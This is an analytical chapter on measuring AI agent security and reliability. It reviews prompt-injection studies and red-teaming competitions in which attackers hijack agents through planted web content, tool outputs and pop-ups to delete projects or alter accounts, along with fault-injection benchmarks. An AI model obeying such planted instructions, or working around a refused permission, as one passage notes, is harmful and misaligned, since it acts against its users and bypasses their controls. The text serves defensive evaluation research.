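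Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers far more. They took 12 published defences, some against injection and others against harmful requests from users, and chose the type of attack they thought most likely to beat each one. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Results for the search on undefended agents show how differently models can compare under the two kinds of test:

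| Model | Stock attack succeeded | Search found a working attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Against the stock attack it looks seven times as safe as the original model, but under the search the difference almost disappears. The extra training did raise the median number of tries the attacker needed from 14 to 37.

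The two percentage columns are measured differently. The stock attack is a single text, while the search succeeds if any of up to 800 texts works. The increase therefore comes partly from better attacks and partly from more attempts, and the published averages do not separate the two. A tester could separate them by also running the stock attack many times.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the result. The defence MELON runs the model a second time under different instructions and compares the tool calls. With Llama 3.3 as the model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test should assume this knowledge and plenty of computing power, because the question is whether the defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.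 This is the usual standard in computer security, and the right one for anybody who claims that a defence is robust.

Ma and colleagues object that attacks of this kind have often involved people and are hard to reproduce or run at scale. Their cheaper test is better suited to checking each new version of a product. A company deciding how to use an agent may also care what an attack costs, since raising the cost will discourage some attackers. But a report of a small-budget test should state the budget. PIGuard's published ASR is 0% for the stock attack, 28.0% for AutoDojo on GPT-4o-mini and 71% for Nasr and colleagues' search on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differ as well as the attackers, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would have a poor idea of how well the defence works.

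In their large study, Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because the study's attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore not evidence that such defences can be broken.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, which shared 29 scenarios with the search. The search found a working attack in 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

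Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, whereas the automated search ran only once, so this does not compare one person with one machine. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. The results suggest that, in 2025, a crowd could find attacks that one automated search missed. Attacker models have improved since then, and the comparison would need repeating before anyone relied on it today.

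### Two public competitions

Gray Swan has run much larger contests on its public platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of another.

| | 2025 competition | Competition published in March 2026 |
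|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Route of attack | User's messages and outside material | Outside material only |

In both competitions, participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Dziemian and colleagues defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final reply. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and only about half of these also passed the check on the reply. The model's reported ASR of 8.5% is therefore lower than it would be under AgentDojo's definition.

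Some conditions made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked some companies to switch off filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but a more skilled group could still have succeeded more often.

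### Success per attempt

Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the 2025 competition and 3.2% for the later one. These rates depend heavily on who took part, so they shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent will fall for an attack. Suppose a skilled attacker breaks an agent in five of ten attempts, and beginners then add 990 attempts that all fail. The rate drops from 50% to 0.5%, though the agent is as vulnerable as before.

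The reported success rate also depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions and report an overall rate of 12.7%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts but judge only the 67,634 that participants chose to submit, so every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure. Dividing by submissions would have given them an overall rate of 12.8%.

Such rates can be misleading, as a result from Nasr and colleagues' contest shows. On one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 23.8% succeeded when the researchers added PromptGuard, which screens for injections. The two challenges probably drew different people, or the same people with better attacks, since PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack.

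The share of scenarios in which anyone found a working attack is a more useful measure than the share of attempts that succeeded. In the competition published in 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models, yet participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results (35%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5% of attempts and all 37 scenarios. Gemini's rate was therefore 17 times as high as Claude's when measured by attempts, but about three times as high when measured by scenarios.

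Reflection reports the same distinction from Gray Swan's test of Reflection's Beam model. An automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios. AgentDojo's stock attack had succeeded against Beam only 3.1% of the time in Reflection's harness, so a reader who saw only that figure would have expected Beam to resist the attacker much better.

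The share of scenarios broken can only rise as people make more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, so comparing them on this measure slightly favours Claude. Fixing the number of attempts in advance is fairer. Zou and colleagues did this with 4,700 attacks selected from their competition. With one attempt per scenario, the 19 models they tested broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within ten attempts, most models had broken their rules in close to 100% of scenarios.

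Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking of models in their competition reflects differences between the models rather than how much attention attackers gave each one. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the attack success rate showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. The argument is convincing for large gaps, such as the one between Gemini and Claude. The researchers warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

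### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern of attacks carrying over from more robust models to less robust ones but not the reverse.

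Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025, along with shared weaknesses among models from the same developer. Selection explains part of the pattern, since an attack that beats a difficult target is likely to be strong. Participants could also reuse a text that had worked on one model against another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would.

The origin of a set of attacks matters as much as its size. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the competition's closed models. Because the researchers chose them this way, the attacks should have a success rate near zero on those same closed models. That result would not be evidence of robustness.

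Using the same attacks on every model also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been clearly the most vulnerable in the open competition, but in the rerun the selected attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The common set makes the test more equal, but it contains more attacks originally used against the weaker models, because participants had broken those models more often.

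The rerun also showed that a recorded success can be partly luck. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same models the attacks had originally beaten, many failed. A comparatively large share worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but the researchers say only that it was at least half. Each attempt in the competition had counted once, so an attack that works nine times in ten and one that works one time in ten could have the same record.

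### One attack counted many times

Many successful attacks may come from very few ideas. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their data, so an attack that differed from another by a single character counted as new. They then searched the successful attacks for groups that had nearly the same wording and worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all submitted by one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also each came from a single person.

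Such a group is an important finding, because a text that works almost anywhere is more dangerous than one made for a single case. But it is one weakness, not 63. If a developer trained a model to recognise that wording, the number of successes would fall sharply while every other weakness remained.

A contest's rules affect how often people repeat the same attacks. The 2025 competition gave some of its prizes for the number of successful attacks, which rewards people for reusing whatever works. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the shortest working attack on each challenge won $200. That encourages people to keep shortening their attacks, but not necessarily to try new ideas.

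Automated attackers also repeat themselves. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 68.75% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39%.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with the most successful new attack hijacking it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked ones that the untrained model was known to fail. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. They think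 the programs kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the extra attacks added little new.

Counting different attacks is harder than counting successes. Both programs included a check for variety, but it measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The groups that Dziemian and colleagues found also depend on similar wording, so the same trick in new words would be counted as a different attack. Sorting attacks by the trick they use is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it requires judging whether two attacks use the same trick.

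Attacks on different kinds of businesses can use the same trick. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many had the same structure whether the agent approved expenses or ordered industrial supplies. A company that tests its purchasing agent and its customer-service agent separately may therefore count the same weakness twice.

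### Later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and newer models, because published attacks soon go out of date. According to Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, most recently in June, July and August. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI include the resulting benchmark in their reports.

Gray Swan has published the software and the scenarios but keeps most of the attacks private, and runs the full set for others on request. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the attacks behind a published score. A score should at least come with the date of the round, since a model that resists last year's attacks may not have been tested against newer ones.

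On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced a challenge with several AI companies and its largest prize pool so far, $300,000. Reflection's November report describes a three-week public contest in which participants use indirect prompt injection against agents in the same harnesses that companies supply to customers. Results from these agents should reflect the risk to users more closely than results from models with their usual filters switched off.

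## Adding ordinary faults to the test

An agent that withstands every attack can still enter the wrong prices because the clerk attached last year's list, or report that it updated a record when the database dropped the change. Most benchmarks leave such faults out. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) points out that widely used tests of tool-using agents assume that every tool works. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability means little unless it specifies what counts as a failure, which operating conditions it covers and what evidence supports it. By that standard, a high score on a test where every tool works is evidence only of how the agent performs under that condition.

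The basic design is again the matched pair, with a fault in place of the attack. Without an attacker's goal to check, the tester must define harm another way. Several of the main studies don't define harm at all and measure only how much less work the agent completes.

### Leaving a way to succeed

As with attacks, a failure counts against the agent only if the task could still be done. An agent given last year's price list, for example, needs some way to notice that the list is out of date, such as a date on the document, and some way to get the current one.

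Researchers keep tasks solvable in different ways. When Xu and colleagues remove something the agent needs, they have a simulated user supply it if the agent asks. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) labels each fault by whether retrying can fix it. Retrying can fix a brief timeout but not a suspended account. If that account is the only route to the data, the best the agent can do is report the problem, and a checker that looks only for a finished task would mark that as a failure.

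The agent also needs a chance to discover the fault before acting on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that reports a successful change to a reservation but leaves it unchanged. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. One agent might do so before telling the customer that the flight has changed, another only afterwards, and another never.

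He and colleagues accept a fault into their test only if the agent could find contradicting evidence before first using the false information. They then check whether the agent found that evidence in time in each run. In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on the false information and the contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the first use in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Only the 17 support the claim that an agent relied on false information despite already having evidence against it. An agent that never checks is arguably at fault too, but that is a different problem for its developer to fix.

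### How AgentPerturb builds its faults

AgentPerturb, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, alters four kinds of input:

- the user's request
- written procedures, such as company policies
- context carried over from earlier work, such as a previous conversation
- the tool contract, meaning the names, descriptions and formats of the tools

Each of the four components can have something missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 families of perturbation. In a coding task, for instance, the tester might remove an error message the agent needs for its diagnosis, leave an obsolete review procedure beside the current one, or list a tool under a name the server does not recognise.

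The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon consists of long tasks across several software applications. Each of ten models attempted every task once without perturbation and once with each family of perturbation, for 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark. All models ran in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI.

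Language models did most of the work of adding the faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also one of the ten models tested, chose what to alter, and a model then wrote the edit. Another model, which had not helped write the edits, checked that each one followed the study's rules for keeping the task intact and that the task would still run. The researchers rejected and regenerated any edit that failed a check. They also used the benchmarks' own software checks where these existed.

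The faults are probably harder than a random sample of everyday ones, because the writing model is told to make an edit that a careless agent would follow and a careful agent would notice. The results therefore show how agents cope with plausible, misleading inputs, but are a poor estimate of how much work a company would lose to faults in a normal week.

### Relative loss

Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks and 68.2 on the perturbed ones. Its relative loss was

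(81.0 − 68.2) / 81.0 = 12.8 / 81.0 = 15.8%.

On Toolathlon, the score fell from 32.0 to 28.3, a loss of 11.6% relative to the clean score. Relative losses make the benchmarks easier to compare, since APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

APEX-Agents scores fell more in points, but Toolathlon scores fell more in percentage terms. Averaged over the ten models, the APEX-Agents score fell by 15.3 points, from 70.3 to 55.0, a loss of 21.8%. The Toolathlon score fell by 6.6 points, from 25.0 to 18.4, a loss of 26.4%. These percentages are calculated from the average scores. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses instead gives 21.6% for APEX-Agents and 29.9% for Toolathlon. The Toolathlon figure is higher by this method because the models with the lowest clean scores lost the largest percentages.

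Relative loss is unreliable when the clean score is unreliable. Claude's clean score of 32.0 on Toolathlon means that it completed 8 of 25 tasks, with a single attempt at each. If it had completed 7, its clean score would have been 28.0 and it would have shown no loss. If it had completed 9, its loss would have been 21.4%. The overall decline is more convincing because all ten models scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks.

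A small relative loss is also not enough to recommend an agent. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, with its score falling from 40.0 to 39.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest loss, 46.6%, but its perturbed score of 47.0 was still higher than Kimi-K3's. A buyer needs to see the clean and perturbed scores as well as the percentage.

### Capability, cost and unnoticed errors

Xu and colleagues compared each model's losses with its family's score on a general capability index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. More capable models tended to lose less on both benchmarks, but the relationship was weak and, with ten models, not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53 on the index and lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 52 and lost 46.6%. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

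In Xu and colleagues' detailed results for five of the models, the most harmful faults also differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, changes to written procedures and redundant information did the most damage, and several combinations were about equally bad. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than anything else. A test that altered only one kind of input could easily miss an agent's main weakness.

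Faults can also make agents use more computation. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on average when faults were added. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. Successes per million tokens, counting tokens from failed runs too, fell by 44%. A company that tracked only how many tasks were completed would miss the extra token use.

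Small edits to tools could do more harm than large ones. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Each figure comes from only about 20 edits, on different mixes of tasks. Still, Xu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message.

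They also read the traces of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two and identified a definite problem in one, where it gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. It never suspected that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

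In one failure described in the study, for example, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. This meant subtracting the multiple at which the target was bought from the acquirer's own multiple, then multiplying the result by the target's earnings. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The perturbation deleted the acquirer's multiple from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The agent neither looked for it nor asked, and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0 million dollars, which is the price of the acquisition.

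The audit covers only failures, so it leaves out agents that noticed a fault and recovered, and can't show how often agents notice faults. It also leaves much of the model's decline unexplained. Only ten of the 30 failures came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell from 88.0 to 47.0, equivalent to losing full credit on about 120 of the 300 runs.

The study was also limited to one harness and one fault at a time. Language models judged whether each edit preserved the goal and left the task solvable, so they may have accepted some invalid edits. The study included only the 25 out of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which the researchers could finish every run within their computing budget, and these may not be typical of the benchmark.

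### Noise, rewording and repetition

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, with four runs per task. They used logs of real interactions to identify common kinds of noise from users, such as contradictory instructions, and from tools, such as truncated results. They then adjusted a noise-writing model's instructions so that its output lowered a reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. This makes the test demanding but also makes the noise partly adversarial, since real faults aren't designed to exploit an agent's weak points.

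Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Noise from tools did more harm than noise from users. On τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a badly worded request from general knowledge, but cannot work out what a broken tool should have returned. This seems to depend on the task. In AgentPerturb's Toolathlon tests, missing information in the request did the most harm, and a model cannot use general knowledge to fill in details such as a filename the user forgot to give.

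Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and models in reasoning mode often produce elaborate explanations for the noise instead of discarding it. In their τ²-Bench results, however, six of the eight models listed both with and without reasoning lost a smaller proportion of their score under tool noise when they used reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 32% of its score without reasoning and 22% with it.

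Gupta varied three things in ReliabilityBench: the number of repetitions *k*, the amount of rewording in the request and the frequency of tool faults. The score is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, this is

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

An attacker who can keep trying has to succeed only once, but people who use an agent every day rely on it to work every time. An agent that completes a task 95% of the time will complete it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

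Rewording requests reduced success from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta's rewordings went beyond synonyms to include irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request. Among the tool faults, limits on how often an agent could call a service appeared to do the most harm, with a 93.75% success rate compared with 98.75% for timeouts. But each of these rates comes from 80 runs, so the gap is four runs. The study used 20 tasks, two repetitions and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so its ranking of faults is less useful than its way of combining the three conditions.

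### Metrics for reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For outcome consistency, they run each task *t* several times and calculate the share of successes, *p*ₜ. Over *T* tasks,

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × sum of (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1. With five runs, a task with four successes contributes (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 and one with three contributes 0.04. An agent that fails every task by doing nothing would get a perfect consistency score, so the metric has to appear beside accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score close to 0 over very many runs, but 0.2 on average over five, because small samples are often lopsided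 by chance.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without faults:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

If faults lower the score, this equals one minus the relative loss. The same calculation gives 68.2 / 81.0 = 0.842 for Claude Opus 5 on APEX-Agents. The cap at 1 prevents an agent from earning extra credit for doing better with faults than without. It also biases the figure slightly downward, because when faults have no real effect, chance can push it below 1 but never above.

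Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to reworded requests and altered data formats in the same way. Predictability is based on whether the agent's confidence matches its results. For safety, a language model looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rates their severity. The score is

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation).

They keep safety out of the overall reliability score, since an average could hide a rare disaster.

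One study tested 15 models with five runs per task on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 customer-service tasks. It injected faults in connections, logins and tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to these faults, and rewording the request distinguished between models much better. Consistency was low throughout, even for recent models. The study used only these two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so an agent with other tools might perform quite differently.

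### Visible and silent faults

The high scores for fault robustness seem to conflict with the losses of more than 20% in AgentPerturb. This is most likely because Rabanser and colleagues mostly injected failures that produce an error message, while AgentPerturb's false descriptions and missing facts produce none. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), agents' recovery rate was 37.15% lower after silent errors than after explicit ones.

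Mazumder and Lia found a similar gap. Their tool, AgentCheck, records a clean run, then repeats it with one tool response changed. Across five agents, the pass rate was 92% for tool failures such as timeouts and refused permissions, but 47.5% for stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the altered response gave the 2011 census figure along with the year. Three agents still presented the figure as current.

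Visible errors can still sharply reduce success if the agent gives up. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) injected connection errors into web tasks performed by GPT-4o agents. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, success fell from 42% to 2%. Telling the agents to refresh the page after an error restored it to 41%. The same instruction did not help on REAL, a set of replica websites, so even a simple fix needs testing in each setting.

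Silent faults, such as stale data, look harder to fix from outside. When Mazumder and Lia made the weakest agent, which ran on Llama, retry failed calls, its pass rate on timeouts rose from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. On stale data, it passed only 3 or 4 times in 10 whatever they tried. Retrying helps with a broken connection, but a database with old prices will return the same prices again. An agent's tolerance of one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate another.

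### Does tolerance of faults predict resistance to attack?

Agents that handle ordinary faults well may also resist some attacks. An agent that checks surprising information against a second source, for example, should catch some stale records and some planted ones. But resisting an injection also requires the agent to recognise that instructions in a document carry no authority. Coping with a timeout does not require this. Some habits may even help with faults while making the agent less safe. An agent that keeps finding ways around obstacles will recover from many faults, but it may also work around a refused permission that it should have respected.

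Two of these studies tested the same agents against both faults and attacks. AgentCheck had ten scenarios for each of its eight ordinary faults and four attacks. Two of its five agents used Gemini in different set-ups.

| Agent | Ordinary faults passed, of 80 | Attacks passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 68 | 37 |
| Gemini-ZS | 59 | 37 |
| Gemini-ReAct | 59 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 35 |
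| Llama | 39 | 38 |

Llama was by far the worst at handling faults and marginally the best at resisting attacks, so the agents' ranking on faults would not have predicted their ranking on attacks. However, the attack scores differ by at most three scenarios, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Stronger attacks might have produced larger differences between the agents and shown that agents that handle faults well are either better or worse at resisting attacks.

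Kara and colleagues tested agents on REAL with a malicious pop-up as well as website faults. Connection errors cut the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 17.0% to 4.5%. In the pop-up test, it clicked the pop-up in 97.3% of tasks, compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 98.2% for GPT-OSS. Because all three models clicked in most tasks, these results can't show whether handling faults well would have protected them.

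Neither study calculates a correlation between the two abilities, and no published study appears to have tested enough agents against strong enough attacks to establish whether one exists. Most research studies faults and attacks separately. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) treats adversarial threats as a different topic from the tool faults it injects.

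Even if a correlation turned up, an average over faults would be an unsafe substitute for an attack test, because an attacker can use the most damaging fault every time. Hunyuan-3-High lost about 10 percentage points on average across all the tool edits, but an attacker who could rewrite tool descriptions could have chosen the kind of edit that caused an average loss of 21 points.

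## Telling resistance apart from inability

An attack on the purchasing clerk's agent can fail for at least four reasons. The agent may read the planted instruction but carry on with the prices. It may never open the page that holds the instruction. It may try to change the supplier's bank account number and fail, perhaps because it can't find the right record. Or it may refuse or question so much of its work that it rarely changes any record. The account number stays the same in all four cases, so each lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by the same amount.

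| Why the attack failed | What the trace contains | Clean completion | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resisted it | The planted text, but no step towards the attacker's goal | High | Little changed |
| The agent never read it | No planted text | High | Little changed |
| The agent couldn't carry it out | Steps towards the attacker's goal, then errors, a wrong page or the step limit | Often low | Usually lower |
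| The agent refuses most work | Refusals and questions, in clean runs too | Low, at least on tasks that look risky | Little changed |

The first two cases produce the same scores, so a tester needs the trace to tell them apart. The other two usually leave signs in the completion figures, which is one reason to publish those figures alongside the attack success rate.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested six open models in three of AgentDojo's environments. A plain injection succeeded in 0.3% of runs against both GLM-4.5 and GPT-oss-120b. GLM-4.5 still completed 78.4% of its tasks, down from 86.0% without an attack. GPT-oss's completion rate fell from 66.7% to 19.6%, because the injection triggered repeated tool calls that ended its runs early. GLM-4.5 probably did resist this injection, but GPT-oss failed at most of the user's tasks as well as the attacker's.

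### Security by incompetence

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between hijacking an agent and getting it to finish the attacker's job. It tested browser agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could post only what an ordinary outside user could, such as a comment or a bug report. The attacker's 21 goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two simple user tasks and two kinds of injection gave 84 cases per agent.

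Each run received two attack scores. For partial success, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For full success, a program checked the site for the result the attacker wanted. These are some of the results for agents without an added defensive prompt:

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved | Achieved, as a share of diverted runs | User task completed |
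|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% | 69.0% |

The fourth column assumes that every full success was also a diversion. The attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in more than half of its runs, but it looks perfectly secure if only full successes are counted. In the published version of the paper, Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They read GPT-4o's traces and found that it often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page even while it was pursuing the attacker's goal in its reasoning.

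The 85.7% figure for o1 is not a rate of attempted serious harm, because merely following a link could count as a diversion. Half of the injections used such a link, claiming that the function the agent needed had moved to another address. These injections diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81% of cases, but it never completed the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that, because Claude worked from screenshots, it may not have seen the rest of the instruction. If so, Claude seemed less able to carry out the attack than it was, partly because it had not read all of it.

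Success at the user's task also doesn't reliably show whether these agents could have carried out the attack. The researchers deliberately chose easy user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post, while many of the attacker's goals took several steps. The agents they tested completed only 2% to 21% of ordinary tasks from an earlier benchmark that used the same two sites.

### Why this kind of safety can disappear

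The earlier formula for exposure can be extended by one step:

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the agent reads the attack, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it tries to comply, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed.

The last factor is low because the agents often lack the ability to finish the attacker's job, and developers are working to make agents more capable. Suppose a newer model were as easy to divert as o1 but could finish the job in 90% of the diverted runs. Under the same attack, its ASR would be 0.857 × 0.90, or 77%, compared with 16.7% for o1. A model as easy to divert as GPT-4o-mini, with the same 90% completion rate, would have an ASR of 48%, compared with zero for GPT-4o-mini.

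A better harness can have the same effect without a new model. Evtimov and colleagues also tried o1 in a second harness, where it could do very little because it didn't follow the required format for actions. They left those runs out of their analysis. Including them would have made o1 look safe in that harness, even though it was the easiest agent to hijack in the other.

The rise isn't inevitable, because developers can also lower the second factor by training models to resist. But clumsiness with web pages no longer protected at least one model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when the model worked through a graphical interface, nearly twice the 8.9% for ordinary tool calls. The contest used simple pages built for the purpose, so its results are only loosely comparable with those from WASP.

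### Agents with little to lose

A low baseline distorts the measured loss of capability as well as the ASR. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the plain injection cut Qwen-3's completion rate by 29.8 points, from 80.7% to 50.9%, and Llama-4's by only 6.3 points, from 22.8% to 16.5%. As a proportion of the clean score, the losses were much closer, at 37% for Qwen-3 and 28% for Llama-4. Chang and colleagues attribute Llama-4's small drop to its low starting point.

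Even the proportional losses are approximate, because the clean scores seem to be simple averages over the user tasks, which gives banking less weight than it has in the attacked scores.

Dividing by the clean score does not correct the attack success rate. On AgentDojo, the plain injection succeeded against Llama-4 in 1.0% of runs and against Qwen-3 in 17.5%. On InjecAgent, where each case starts just as the agent receives the attack, it succeeded against Llama-4 in 50.1% of cases and against Qwen-3 in 8.5%. The two benchmarks have different goals, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, Llama-4 followed about half of the injections when one or two tool calls were enough, so its low rate on AgentDojo probably comes from failing to complete the longer tasks rather than from resistance.

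### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to screen agents for basic tool use, for example with Shaw's ten simple trial tasks. This would catch a case like o1's in the second WASP harness. It would probably not catch Llama-4, which can call a tool but struggles with whole tasks.

Testers can also drop tasks that the agent rarely completes without an attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* dropped tasks with clean success rates of 0% and 10% but kept one at 20%, a difference of only one run in ten. Under one attack, the robot completed that task in four of five runs. The paper suggests that the injection may have drawn the robot's attention to an object it needed, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the increase. Dropping tasks also limits the result to easier tasks, so testers should set the threshold in advance and report which tasks they removed.

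Counting every attack that diverts the agent, even if the attacker's goal isn't achieved, better measures whether the agent resisted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this on WASP. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead adds an easier goal to WASP, in which the agent only has to click a link to an outside website. Almost any working agent can do that, so a failed attack is stronger evidence that the agent resisted. However, a click does much less damage than deleting a project, and an agent that clicks might still have refused to delete anything.

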